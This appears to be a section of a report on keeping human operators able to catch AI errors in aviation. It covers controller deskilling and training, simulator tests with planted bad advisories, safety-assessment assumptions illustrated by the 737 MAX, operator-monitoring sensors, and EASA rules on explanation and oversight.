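AI conflict-resolution aids are still experimental, so nobody can yet repeat this test with controllers who have used one for years. The closest long-term evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on live video, much as inspection software marks damage on an engine blade.

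*Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced this software. When working without it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections, which are that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

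A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that was not statistically significant.

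The trial's results for experienced doctors are still compatible with a modest decline, of up to about 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, while the Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The experienced Norwegian doctors also performed only about 180 colonoscopies each with the software, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of years of use.

Shorter experiments suggest that how people use AI help affects how well they perform without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked a simulated AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once the AI was removed. Their performance depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked for help, although weaker solvers may also have reasoned less for themselves.

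*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review that found a similar pattern. In several studies, generative AI improved people's work while they had it, but they did no better, and sometimes worse, without it. Doing no better is a reason to doubt that working with an aid will teach someone to work without it, but it is not evidence of de-skilling, since people still learning a task have little skill to lose.

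### Should new controllers start without the aid?

Aviation has already had a version of this problem with conventional automation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* recounts how a senior pilot coined the phrase "children of the magenta line" for younger pilots who depended on the autopilot and the coloured route on their displays, and who lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand.

Rorie, Kiken and colleagues (2011) studied the order of training for controllers in *A Preliminary Investigation of Training Order for Introducing NextGen Tools*. Eleven students took a 16-week course that covered both manual methods and tools for detecting conflicts, checking new routes and sending text messages to aircraft. Six learned the manual methods first, and five learned the tools first.

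All five students who started with the tools said it would have been better to learn manual methods first. They had felt unprepared at the halfway test, even for routine radio calls. The test included aircraft that could communicate only by voice, and these students had little practice with them. Moving to manual methods felt like starting the course again, and several said the tools had encouraged them to "slack off". Students who had learned manual methods first said they still looked for conflicts before the software alerted them. All of these are opinions from a debriefing, which included no performance scores.

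Using an aid early in training does not always make people dependent on it. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, taught 16 aerospace students five rules for resolving conflicts. Half of them also practised with a solution space diagram, the display that shades unsafe headings and speeds. When the researchers took the diagram away, both groups performed about equally well, and those who had used it thought more about wider goals. The experiment lasted only two days. The diagram left the choice to the student, whereas the tools in the California course found the conflicts automatically.

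*Brainrot* (2026) describes a similar problem in software engineering. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, 52 novice engineers learned with or without generative AI. Those with AI were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, especially if they used it passively. Of these skills, debugging is the most like supervising an AI, because both require finding faults in work that looks finished.

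People therefore probably need some experience of doing a task unaided to supervise it well. Expert controllers in the ARTIMATION trial judged each proposal against a solution they already had in mind, and a person who has never worked out a solution has little to compare with the software's. Nobody knows how much experience is enough. It would be sensible to teach the unaided task first and have trainees pass a test in it before they use the aid.

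Training should cover the skills an operator would need if the aid failed or gave bad advice, and can drop the rest. Rorie and colleagues accept that today's manual methods may matter less as more aircraft carry newer equipment. But shortening basic training is risky. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand-flying assumes pilots mastered the skill in the first place.

### How to keep skills in use

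US guidance for airlines already covers this in detail, though it is voluntary and concerns conventional automation. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand in normal service, at times for a whole departure or arrival. The captain should decide when this is sensible, based on weather, traffic and tiredness. The agency advises against quotas for hand flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

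Pilots need to practise more than flying by hand if the computer still navigates. The pilots in Casner's study would also have needed to practise tracking their position and diagnosing faults. A controller could do the equivalent by turning off the aid's proposals for an hour, and an inspector by examining some photographs without the software's marks. Organisations will naturally schedule this practice when work is quiet, so staff will also need a simulator to practise for busy periods.

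The FAA suggests including unexpected events in simulator sessions, because pilots know the standard exercises so well that these may not reveal their underlying skill. One example is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from a controller. Sessions should also include partial failures, faulty sensors and problems that have no checklist. In exercises with handling problems, pilots should continue to a landing, since stabilising the aircraft is only part of the job.

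Under European rules, airline pilots normally take a proficiency check every six months, controllers must have refresher training that includes emergencies, and engineers who release aircraft to service need recurrent training every two years. However, a controller could meet these general requirements without ever having to reject a bad proposal from an AI.

Before it was amended in July 2026, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required staff to have sufficient "AI literacy", as the head of training at a Spanish flight school notes in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A literacy course is useful for teaching a system's limits, but it doesn't replace practice. EASA's 2024 guidance for AI developers also covers staff competence.

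### A sample simulator session for a controller

A useful session would include correct advice, subtly wrong advice and the loss of the aid, without telling the controller when to expect each. The following hypothetical design takes its basic structure from *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, in which controllers worked for eight minutes with high automation, eight with normal equipment, and eight with high automation that malfunctioned.

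In this 40-minute version, the aid proposes a solution to each conflict, and the controller can accept, change or reject it.

| Part of the session | What happens | What the instructor measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice (12 minutes) | The aid makes six good proposals | Response time, what the controller checks, good proposals rejected |
| Subtly wrong advice (12 minutes) | The aid makes five good proposals and one bad one | Whether and when the controller notices, quality of the replacement, good proposals rejected |
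| Loss of the aid (16 minutes) | Proposals stop while two conflicts are developing | Time to notice, time to the first useful clearance, conflicts missed, workload |

For the bad proposal, suppose two aircraft are on crossing tracks at 35,000 feet, and the aid proposes turning one of them 20 degrees to the right to pass behind the other. This would normally be a good solution, but a third aircraft is flying parallel to the one that would turn, 10 miles to its right, and both are covering 8 miles a minute. The controller has recently brought the third aircraft down to 35,000 feet, while the aid still shows it at 37,000. If the controller accepts the turn, the turning aircraft and the third aircraft will be less than 5 miles apart in just under two minutes.

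The test is fair because the radar label shows the correct altitude. Borst, Visser and colleagues used a similar trick in their training exercises, where a third aircraft could make the usual best solution create a new conflict. If the controller accepts the bad turn, the instructor should let the exercise continue. A controller who reverses the turn 40 seconds later has done worse than one who rejects it at once, but much better than one who never notices.

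An alarm should signal the loss of the aid only some of the time. The first conflict should then be at least five minutes away, because understanding a head-on conflict and resolving it with a gentle turn can take almost four minutes. The controller then handles all the traffic until the session ends, which shows whether they can plan ahead as well as deal with the immediate problem.

Instructors should also record workload and fatigue. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found that students in a simulated control task resolved fewer of the conflicts their aid had missed when they felt busier or more tired than usual. Asking about trust is less informative because the findings are mixed. Students resolved more of these conflicts when they trusted the aid more than usual, but in the group's earlier experiment,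 higher trust went with slower responses. Counting the errors that controllers catch is more direct than asking how much they trust the aid.

The order and number of errors should vary between sessions, and some sessions should contain none, or controllers will learn to expect one bad proposal in the second part. One error in 12 proposals is also far more than a usable aid should make, so the instructor should explain the real error rate afterwards. Otherwise, controllers might reject good advice when they return to work.

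A few sessions reveal little about one controller. Someone who catches 80% of these errors still has about a one in six chance of catching eight out of eight (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Results from 100 controllers would be much more useful because they would show which kinds of error people usually miss.

### What aviation professionals fear

Many people who work in aviation worry about de-skilling. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports an EASA survey in which 231 aviation professionals rated eight hypothetical uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7. The average score was 4.4, and the de-skilling case scored lowest, at 3.62.

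The scenario is set in 2035, when an AI-based system keeps aircraft apart and communicates with their pilots. A controller supervises the system, steps in about once a year and trains in a simulator every three months. Then a cyberattack disables the system in heavy traffic, and the controller has to take over. Of the 204 people who rated their comfort with their own skills in this situation, 53% were uncomfortable and 32% were comfortable.

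Those who found the situation unacceptable most often asked for regular manual practice, evidently not reassured by simulator training every three months. One wrote, "Skills should be used regularly in a live environment to keep them current."

The score is low partly because the scenario describes a disaster. Another scenario, in which a controller works alongside an AI that directs the traffic and no disaster occurs, averaged 4.71. Respondents seem less worried about AI controlling traffic than about having to take over from it suddenly after years with little practice.

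The survey is weak evidence about aviation staff as a whole. EASA circulated it among people already interested in its AI work and promoted it online, and it was open for three weeks, closing in January 2024. About 78% of respondents were senior professionals. Berlenga does not report how many respondents were controllers, so many were probably imagining a job they did not do. EASA (2025) listed de-skilling among the main concerns when it published the results, but the survey measured how people felt and did not test their skills.

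### Can training make up for poor design?

Training may be the wrong remedy if an aid makes its own errors hard to catch. Griffiths and colleagues gave 204 students the same manual practice, then randomly assigned them to one of two simulated aids. One highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and students decided whether they would conflict. The other resolved conflicts by itself. Both aids missed the same six of 30 conflicts, which students with the simpler aid resolved faster. Experienced controllers might respond differently, but in this study the simpler design improved recovery from the aid's misses without extra practice.

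Designers have other options. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* describes a system that estimates a controller's alertness from brain activity and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation to match. Outside aviation, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that skill loss depends on how people interact with an AI assistant. It adds that assistants that withhold the answer can prevent skill loss, but had not yet been shown to leave people better off than no AI.

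The objection is strongest where the operator lacks time or information. If software returns a conflict to the operator too late to resolve, practice will not help. Casner and colleagues question whether training can make people much better at monitoring a system that rarely fails. Operators still need training, though, because even a well-designed aid can stop working, and someone then has to do the job without it.

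Simulator results can help an air navigation service provider decide whether to give controllers more practice or change the aid. More practice is a reasonable response if one controller misses an error that most colleagues catch, but if most trained controllers miss the same error, the provider should change the aid.

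## How far can a safety assessment rely on a person to catch AI errors?

A safety assessment can count on a person to catch some of an AI system's errors, but there is rarely evidence that the person will catch nearly all of them. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, showed what can happen when designers expect too much of pilots. Those aircraft used conventional automation, and the same mistake could be harder to find before an accident with AI, because developers cannot list in advance all the ways a learned model might fail.

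### The person as a barrier

Engineers begin a safety assessment by listing what each system does and asking what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. They classify each outcome as having no safety effect or as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Worse outcomes have to be rarer. For airliners, US guidance allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, and a major one about once in 100,000.

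Engineers make assumptions about the pilots when they judge how bad a fault's outcome would be. Suppose a fault pushes an aircraft's nose down. If the pilots correct it within seconds, the fault might count as major, which is acceptable up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. If nobody corrects it, the aircraft crashes, and the limit is about once in a billion flight hours. Assuming that the pilots will correct the fault can therefore make it acceptable 10,000 times as often. For that to be safe, they must fail to correct it no more than once in 10,000 times.

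The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its 2024 guidance on safety assessments, lets manufacturers take the crew's response into account, but not "in lieu of appropriate system design". They should also consider what would happen if the crew responded late or did nothing.

To stop an accident, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, have time to respond, and have controls that work. A controller who immediately spots a bad clearance still cannot correct it while another pilot is talking on the frequency.

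### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that MCAS moved the stabiliser when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, but only if a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

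Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement, pull back on the control column, and immediately use the trim switches to relieve the force on the column. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the electric motor with two cutout switches and then adjusting the stabiliser by hand. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

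The company had pilots try this in a simulator, but moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots felt the controls become heavier and saw the nose drop, but got none of the other alerts that a faulty sensor would cause.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with one angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. The first officer had to ask a controller how high they were. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them, and MCAS acted more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements,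 and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several activations, the captain turned off the stabiliser motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew finished the flight by adjusting the stabiliser by hand. The response Boeing assumed was therefore possible, but even this crew did not make it immediately.

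After the first crash, the FAA ordered more detailed instructions for pilots. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, and one of its sensors soon read 59 degrees higher than the other. The crew used the cutout switches after MCAS activated for the second time. The stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The switches had also cut off the electric trim that could have relieved the force. The recorder shows two short electric adjustments about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

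The Lion Air accident crew noticed that something was wrong but apparently never identified what it was. The Ethiopian crew understood enough to turn off the stabiliser motor, but then had no easy way to restore normal control. Testing only whether pilots recognise a moving stabiliser would not have revealed either problem.

### What the NTSB recommended and what US law changed

In September 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. In seven recommendations, it asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the MAX, accounting for every alert that a fault could cause, and to require other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it recommended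 that the FAA set standards for tools that help crews identify the most urgent action, and then require such tools.

These findings drew on preliminary accident reports, but the weakness was not new. The NTSB noted that a joint 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The U.S. Code now requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. Flight manuals must describe the system and what to do if it fails. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Congress also told the FAA to require safety assessments with realistic pilot response times for significant design changes.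 The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing airliner systems.

Another provision, in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, stops the FAA from approving a new airliner unless the manufacturer has shown that its assumptions about response times are realistic and based on test data, analysis or another technical method. However, this provision takes effect only after the FAA has issued regulations based on an expert review. Under the act, the agency decides which regulations are necessary, which gives it a good deal of control over when the requirement begins.

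### Illustration 1: how many errors get through?

If one in every 10,000 advisories from an AI-based system is wrong, and controllers miss 10% of the wrong ones, then one advisory in 100,000 is wrong and goes unnoticed. At a centre that handles a million advisories a year, the system would make 100 errors and controllers would miss 10 of them.

If the errors look plausible, controllers might miss half. Then 50 get through, five times as many, although the system is no less accurate and the controllers are no less skilled. The correct calculation is:

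Chance that an error gets through = chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the person misses it when the AI is wrong

Engineers can use a person's general error rate as the chance that the person will miss an AI error only if the person's errors are independent of the AI's. They are not independent if the person and the AI rely on the same faulty radar data, or if the AI's wrong advice persuades the person.

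THERP, a method from the nuclear industry for estimating human error, assumes that when two tasks are highly dependent, failing the first raises the probability of failing the second from N to (1 + N) ÷ 2, so 10% becomes 55%. The rule shows that specialists consider an increase of this size plausible. But it reflects expert judgement and was meant for a series of human actions, so it does not show that controllers would miss 55% of an AI's errors.

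Improving the AI can also make the person a weaker barrier. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors. Controllers miss 5% of the 90 that are obvious and 55% of the 10 that are plausible, so on average they miss 10 errors, or 10%. An update then removes 80 of the obvious errors. The system now makes 20 errors, and controllers miss an average of 6, or 30%. Assessors who still assumed a 10% miss rate would expect 2 missed errors.

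### Illustration 2: is there enough time?

Suppose a controller has accepted a bad turn and has 90 seconds to correct it before two aircraft lose separation. On average, controllers take 25 seconds to notice the problem, 20 to work out what is wrong, and 25 to give a new instruction and see the aircraft respond. The average total is therefore 70 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds to spare.

But some controllers will take longer than average to respond, so the table assumes a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The first set of results uses a bell curve, and the second uses a distribution with the same average and spread but in which very slow responses are more common.

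| Time available | Too late, bell curve | Too late, more very slow responses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 69% | 66% |
| 90 seconds | 16% | 15% |
| 110 seconds | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| 145 seconds | 0.01% | 0.3% |

The choice of distribution hardly changes the predicted number of late responses at 90 seconds, but at 145 seconds one distribution predicts more than 30 times as many as the other. A trial with 30 controllers could not show which was right.

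Measured response times vary widely too. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024) reviewed the evidence for the FAA. In simulator studies from the early 1980s, pilots took two to three seconds to detect an urgent alert, five to six to decide what to do, and one to two to begin responding, a total of 8 to 11 seconds. In early tests of the collision-avoidance system TCAS, pilots responded in one to seven seconds. With a later prototype that warned them about the other aircraft 40 seconds beforehand, they took less than two seconds on average.

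People take longer to respond when a problem is unclear. When investigators simulated the 2009 flight that ditched in the Hudson River, they allowed 35 seconds for the crew to recognise the bird strike and the loss of thrust, and decide what to do. In another experiment, pilots commanded a descent, but the automation levelled the aircraft off because descending further would have made it fly too fast. Only 7 of 16 pilots assessed the situation correctly, and they took 18 seconds on average. When the display showed the conflict between the pilot's command and the automation, all of them responded correctly.

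A wrong advisory usually comes without an alarm, so the 8 to 11 seconds for an urgent alert is probably too short for most AI errors. A manufacturer would need to measure how long people take to notice that a normal-looking suggestion is wrong.

### Where the figures can come from

The most direct way to measure how often people miss AI errors is to plant errors in a simulator and count the misses. If controllers miss 10 out of 100, their true miss rate is probably between about 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to be useful. But showing with 95% confidence that people miss fewer than one error in 10,000 would take about 30,000 planted errors with no misses.

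Trials also tend to overstate how well people perform. Cardosi and colleagues say that simulator results must be considered the "best case", and that professional test pilots are poor predictors of how ordinary pilots behave. The FAA tests that help decide what training pilots need usually involve only two or three crews, plus the agency's own pilots. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from GAMA, a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, adds that rare errors may not occur during a test, and that deliberately setting one up can prime the participants.

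Human reliability methods such as THERP can estimate the probability of human error in events too rare to test. An analyst starts with a typical error rate for a task, such as reading a gauge, and adjusts it for stress, time pressure and whether one error makes another more likely. These rates come mostly from other industries and older equipment, and they may not apply to someone judging a neural network's advice. Cardosi and colleagues found no valid method that could reliably predict what pilots would do in real operations. Such estimates are more useful for comparing two designs than for showing that either is safe.

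GAMA proposes an analysis that doesn't use probabilities. A team of human factors specialists, pilots, system designers and safety engineers lists the errors a crew might make, judges how serious each would be, adds safeguards and judges the errors again. The analysis can cover an error that no test has produced, but only if someone on the team thinks of it.

In a hazard analysis, engineers can ask what each equipment fault would cause, or work backwards from an accident to the faults that could lead to it. Boeing's analysis included unwanted MCAS activation but left out the alerts that would come with it. To avoid this gap with AI, engineers could take a fault such as an out-of-date aircraft position and write down everything the operator would see, even if the screen would look normal. This works less well for model errors that don't come from a faulty component or input, because engineers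 have no fault to start from.

Data from normal service covers real people in real conditions, but incident records mostly contain errors that somebody noticed. An air navigation service provider could find some of the unnoticed errors by replaying recorded advisories, identifying the wrong ones and checking how many its controllers had accepted. If the system made 100 errors a year and controllers missed 10% of them, the provider could estimate the miss rate reasonably well after one year of service, but not before the system entered service. A committee's recommendations, published by the FAA (2022), include telling airlines what a safety assessment assumes and using the airlines' experience to check those assumptions.

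Accident data is harder to use because there is so little of it. In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, the FAA assessed the risk and allowed the aircraft to keep flying. The second crash came three months later. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the process, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 assessment with the panel.

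A safety assessment should rely on a person to catch AI errors only to the extent that trials can measure. If controllers catch nine out of ten of the system's own typical errors in a realistic trial, the assessment can reasonably use that figure. The design has to provide the rest of the protection, for example through separate conventional software that checks each proposed clearance for conflicts.

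### Sensors that monitor the operator

Sensors can detect signs that a person is becoming less reliable at catching AI errors. Eye trackers can show that a pilot has stopped looking at an instrument, and the CODA assistant for controllers uses brain activity, skin conductance and pulse to estimate workload, stress and fatigue. A system could then give the person fewer tasks, request help from a colleague, or stop relying on that person's approval.

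Sensors that detect tiredness or distraction have limited benefit because people also miss errors when they are alert. Suppose controllers miss 10 out of 100 AI errors, five because they are tired or distracted and five because the advice looks right. If a sensor detects 80% of the cases of tiredness or distraction and its warning always restores attention in time, it prevents four misses and leaves six. An eye tracker can record that a controller looked at the correct aircraft, but not whether the controller understood the problem.

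Accuracy is also a limit, since even at its best the machine-learning system that distinguished startle from surprise misclassified about one event in seven. Another approach is to monitor decisions instead of the body. Causse and colleagues describe the Cognitive Shadow, which learns how a pilot usually decides whether to abandon a landing and warns the pilot when they choose differently. In a test with three pilots, models of individual pilots predicted about 89% of their decisions. If that rate held in service, about one in nine ordinary decisions could set off a warning.

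Heart and brain recordings can also reveal health information unrelated to the task. Pilots and controllers need medical certificates to work, so they have good reason to worry about who can see the data. The EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, which leaves employers some room to use these sensors. It would be sensible to process the data on the equipment itself, delete it after the shift, and keep it from managers. Investigators might want the recordings after an accident, so staff should know beforehand whether any will exist.

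For these reasons, sensors are best treated as an additional safeguard. If a safety assessment depends on the operator catching nearly every error, relying on a sensor to ensure that the operator does so would improve it little.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France 447.

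If a safety assessment assumes that a controller will catch every bad clearance, any that gets through looks like the controller's mistake. But the assumption may have been unrealistic from the start, and the controller may never have seen it. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the role expected of the person is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

Aviation's defenders can reply that the industry has spent decades learning to investigate errors without looking for someone to punish. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. Federal law limits the release of reports from several safety programmes but makes an exception for data that no longer identifies anyone, so researchers can still learn from it. When the NTSB published its 737 MAX recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said they concerned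 the gap between Boeing's assumptions and what crews experienced, and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

This answers Elish well for safety investigations, but courts and employers can still blame individuals. Reporting also depends on people knowing that something went wrong, so a controller who accepts a bad advisory and sees no consequences has no reason to report it.

A second reply is based on the captain's responsibility for the flight, which the pilots' union ALPA says Congress has affirmed. In an emergency, someone has to be able to decide what to do without first establishing who is at fault. Many captains would also not want to give up this responsibility, because they would lose the authority to reject a machine's advice.

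That argument is strong when the captain can reject the advice, but much weaker when the crew has too little time or, as with MCAS before the first crash, has not been told that the system exists. A captain's responsibility for the flight also does not remove a manufacturer's responsibility for the design. The 2026 convictions of Air France and Airbus over flight 447 show that blame does not always stay with the crew, but they came almost 17 years after the crash.

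Manufacturers could make later disputes easier to settle by recording what they expect the operator to notice, how long the operator will have, and what evidence supports those expectations. If an operator then misses an error that most trained colleagues also missed in trials, the record would be evidence that the design was at fault.

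## What must applicants show regulators about the human role?

Applicants already have to show that pilots can use new cockpit equipment safely, but European aviation rules don't yet set specific requirements for the human role in AI-based systems. (An applicant is an organisation seeking a regulator's approval, such as an aircraft manufacturer or an air navigation service provider.) EASA has published detailed guidance and proposed a first set of rules. It wants evidence that operators can understand an AI's output, judge it and take over when necessary, but applicants mostly have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

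### What cockpit rules already require

The main European rule is CS 25.1302, which EASA added to its specifications for large aeroplanes in 2007. The United States has had a nearly identical rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, since 2013.

Under these rules, a manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely do the tasks the equipment is meant for. Pilots must have the controls and information they need, in a clear form, and be able to use them as quickly as the task demands. Where safety depends on it, they must be able to see the effects of their actions. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" and let pilots intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also help pilots manage the errors they are likely to make using the equipment.

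EASA considers it impossible to predict the probability of pilot errors, so manufacturers do not have to calculate it. They rely instead on design reviews and trials with pilots.

Most of this carries over to AI. A pilot in turbulence must be able to read a list of diversion airports, whether a neural network or a hand-written formula ranked them. EASA regards CS 25.1302 as a valid starting point for Level 1 systems and a base for further requirements at Level 2.

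Predictability is harder to show. A frozen model is predictable to an engineer, who gets the same answer by rerunning it with the same inputs, but a pilot may not be able to tell when a change in the inputs will change the answer. For example, a diversion assistant might rank Hanover first one evening and Bremen first the next because the wind has changed slightly. A manufacturer could test predictability by asking pilots to predict the ranking before they see it.

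The rules on errors are also incomplete, because they cover only mistakes that pilots make in using the equipment, such as selecting the wrong mode. With an AI assistant, the more important problem may be that the software makes a mistake and the pilot believes it. The pilots who chose Hanover in the Hamburg experiment had no trouble operating the tablet, so testing its controls and display would not have revealed this problem.

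### The gap in air traffic control

Air traffic control has fewer existing human-factors requirements. The main European regulation on air traffic services, 2017/373, covers controllers' stress, fatigue, rosters and use of psychoactive substances. But EASA points out that the regulation doesn't require anyone to consider human factors when designing equipment or introducing new technology. A provider that changes its system must assess the safety of the change, including the "human elements", but not necessarily from a human-factors perspective.

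With no rule in place, EASA refers providers to existing material, such as the human performance assessment process that the SESAR Joint Undertaking published in 2018. A project team using this process works out what a new system will change for the people involved, identifies possible problems, tests the design with those people and collects the evidence. The team must support four claims: that people's roles suit human abilities and limits, that the equipment supports their tasks, that teams can still communicate and work together, and that the organisation has planned the transition.

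This works well for AI because the team can find problems while the design is still easy to change. For example, if software takes over the search for conflicts from a planning controller, the team would ask whether the tactical controller has lost a second opinion. However, a research process like this is not binding, and a provider under pressure to save money could do less.

### What is binding, proposed or only guidance

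| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1302 and 14 CFR 25.1302 | Applied in certification | Pilots' use of cockpit equipment |
| Regulation 2017/373 | Binding | Safety of changes to air traffic systems, including human elements |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but reaches aircraft and air traffic systems through aviation's own rules | Human oversight of high-risk AI |
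| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (2024) | Guidance | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 (June 2026) | Proposed guidance | Level 3 and further kinds of AI |
| Second rule proposal | Still awaited in September 2026 | How the specifications apply in each part of aviation |

Guidance can still become binding for a particular project. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) says the agency was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, extra requirements for features the ordinary rules do not cover.

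EASA publishes draft rules such as NPA 2025-07 for comment before it issues its final opinions and decisions (EASA, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*). The consultation on NPA 2025-07 ran for four months, until 10 March 2026, according to EASA's register, although AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that it would last three. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency had not published its replies to the comments by 10 September.

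NPA 2025-07 contains only general specifications. A second proposal will connect them to existing rules on subjects such as aircraft design, flight operations and air traffic services. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists 14 regulations and three other sets of rules that the agency intends to amend. They include the pilot and controller licensing rules, which could eventually require practice in rejecting bad advice from an AI. EASA promised the second proposal for 2026, but it was not in the agency's register in late July, and Ryan still described it as a future step in September.

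Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. Issue 2 covers only machine learning, so it excludes a rule-based agent such as Hawk, even though a controller would supervise Hawk in much the same way as they would supervise a neural network. EASA accepted comments on Issue 3 until 12 August.

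### What an explanation has to do

EASA's 2024 guidance consists mainly of numbered objectives for applicants. For each relevant output, EASA asks the applicant to work out what explanation the operator needs (objective EXP-10). The explanation should be clear (EXP-11), relevant (EXP-12), suitably detailed (EXP-13), available at the right time (EXP-15) and valid (EXP-17). Operators should also be able to ask for more (EXP-16).

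The objective on relevance, EXP-12, is the most useful, because EASA defines a relevant explanation as one that lets the person assess whether a decision or action is appropriate. Most of the air traffic trials instead measured things such as whether controllers liked or accepted the advice. To test whether an explanation meets EXP-12, an applicant would have to include some inappropriate advice in the trial.

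EASA suggests that an explanation could include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. A controller doesn't have time to read all of this during a conflict. When the system proposes a turn, the most useful details might be which aircraft it included in its calculation and how old its altitude data is, because the controller can check both against the radar.

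EASA's guidance on how detailed explanations should be is less convincing. It says that someone who trusts a system may accept less detail, while someone who doesn't may want more. This is probably true, but a controller who trusts a system too much would then get the least help in finding its mistakes. It would be safer to base the amount of detail on what people need to catch an error, and to test this with people who already trust the system.

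The right time for an explanation depends on the situation. If a system is going to lower the landing gear, EASA wants the crew to know beforehand, because lowering the gear affects the aircraft's performance. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards. EASA also counts what operators learn about the system in training as a form of explanation, which it calls "latent explainability". This approach is realistic, but an explanation given after an urgent action cannot help anyone stop it, so the design needs another safeguard against wrong actions.

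EASA expects the need for explanation to change with the AI level.

| Level | Expected change in how people and system interact | Explanation the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | None | Nothing beyond existing practice |
| 1B | Medium | Enough to support a decision |
| 2A | Medium | Enough to cooperate, with feedback on what the system has done |
| 2B | High | Enough to discuss options and pursue a shared goal |
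| 3A | Very high | Enough to override the system when needed |
| 3B | Not applicable | None, because there is no operator |

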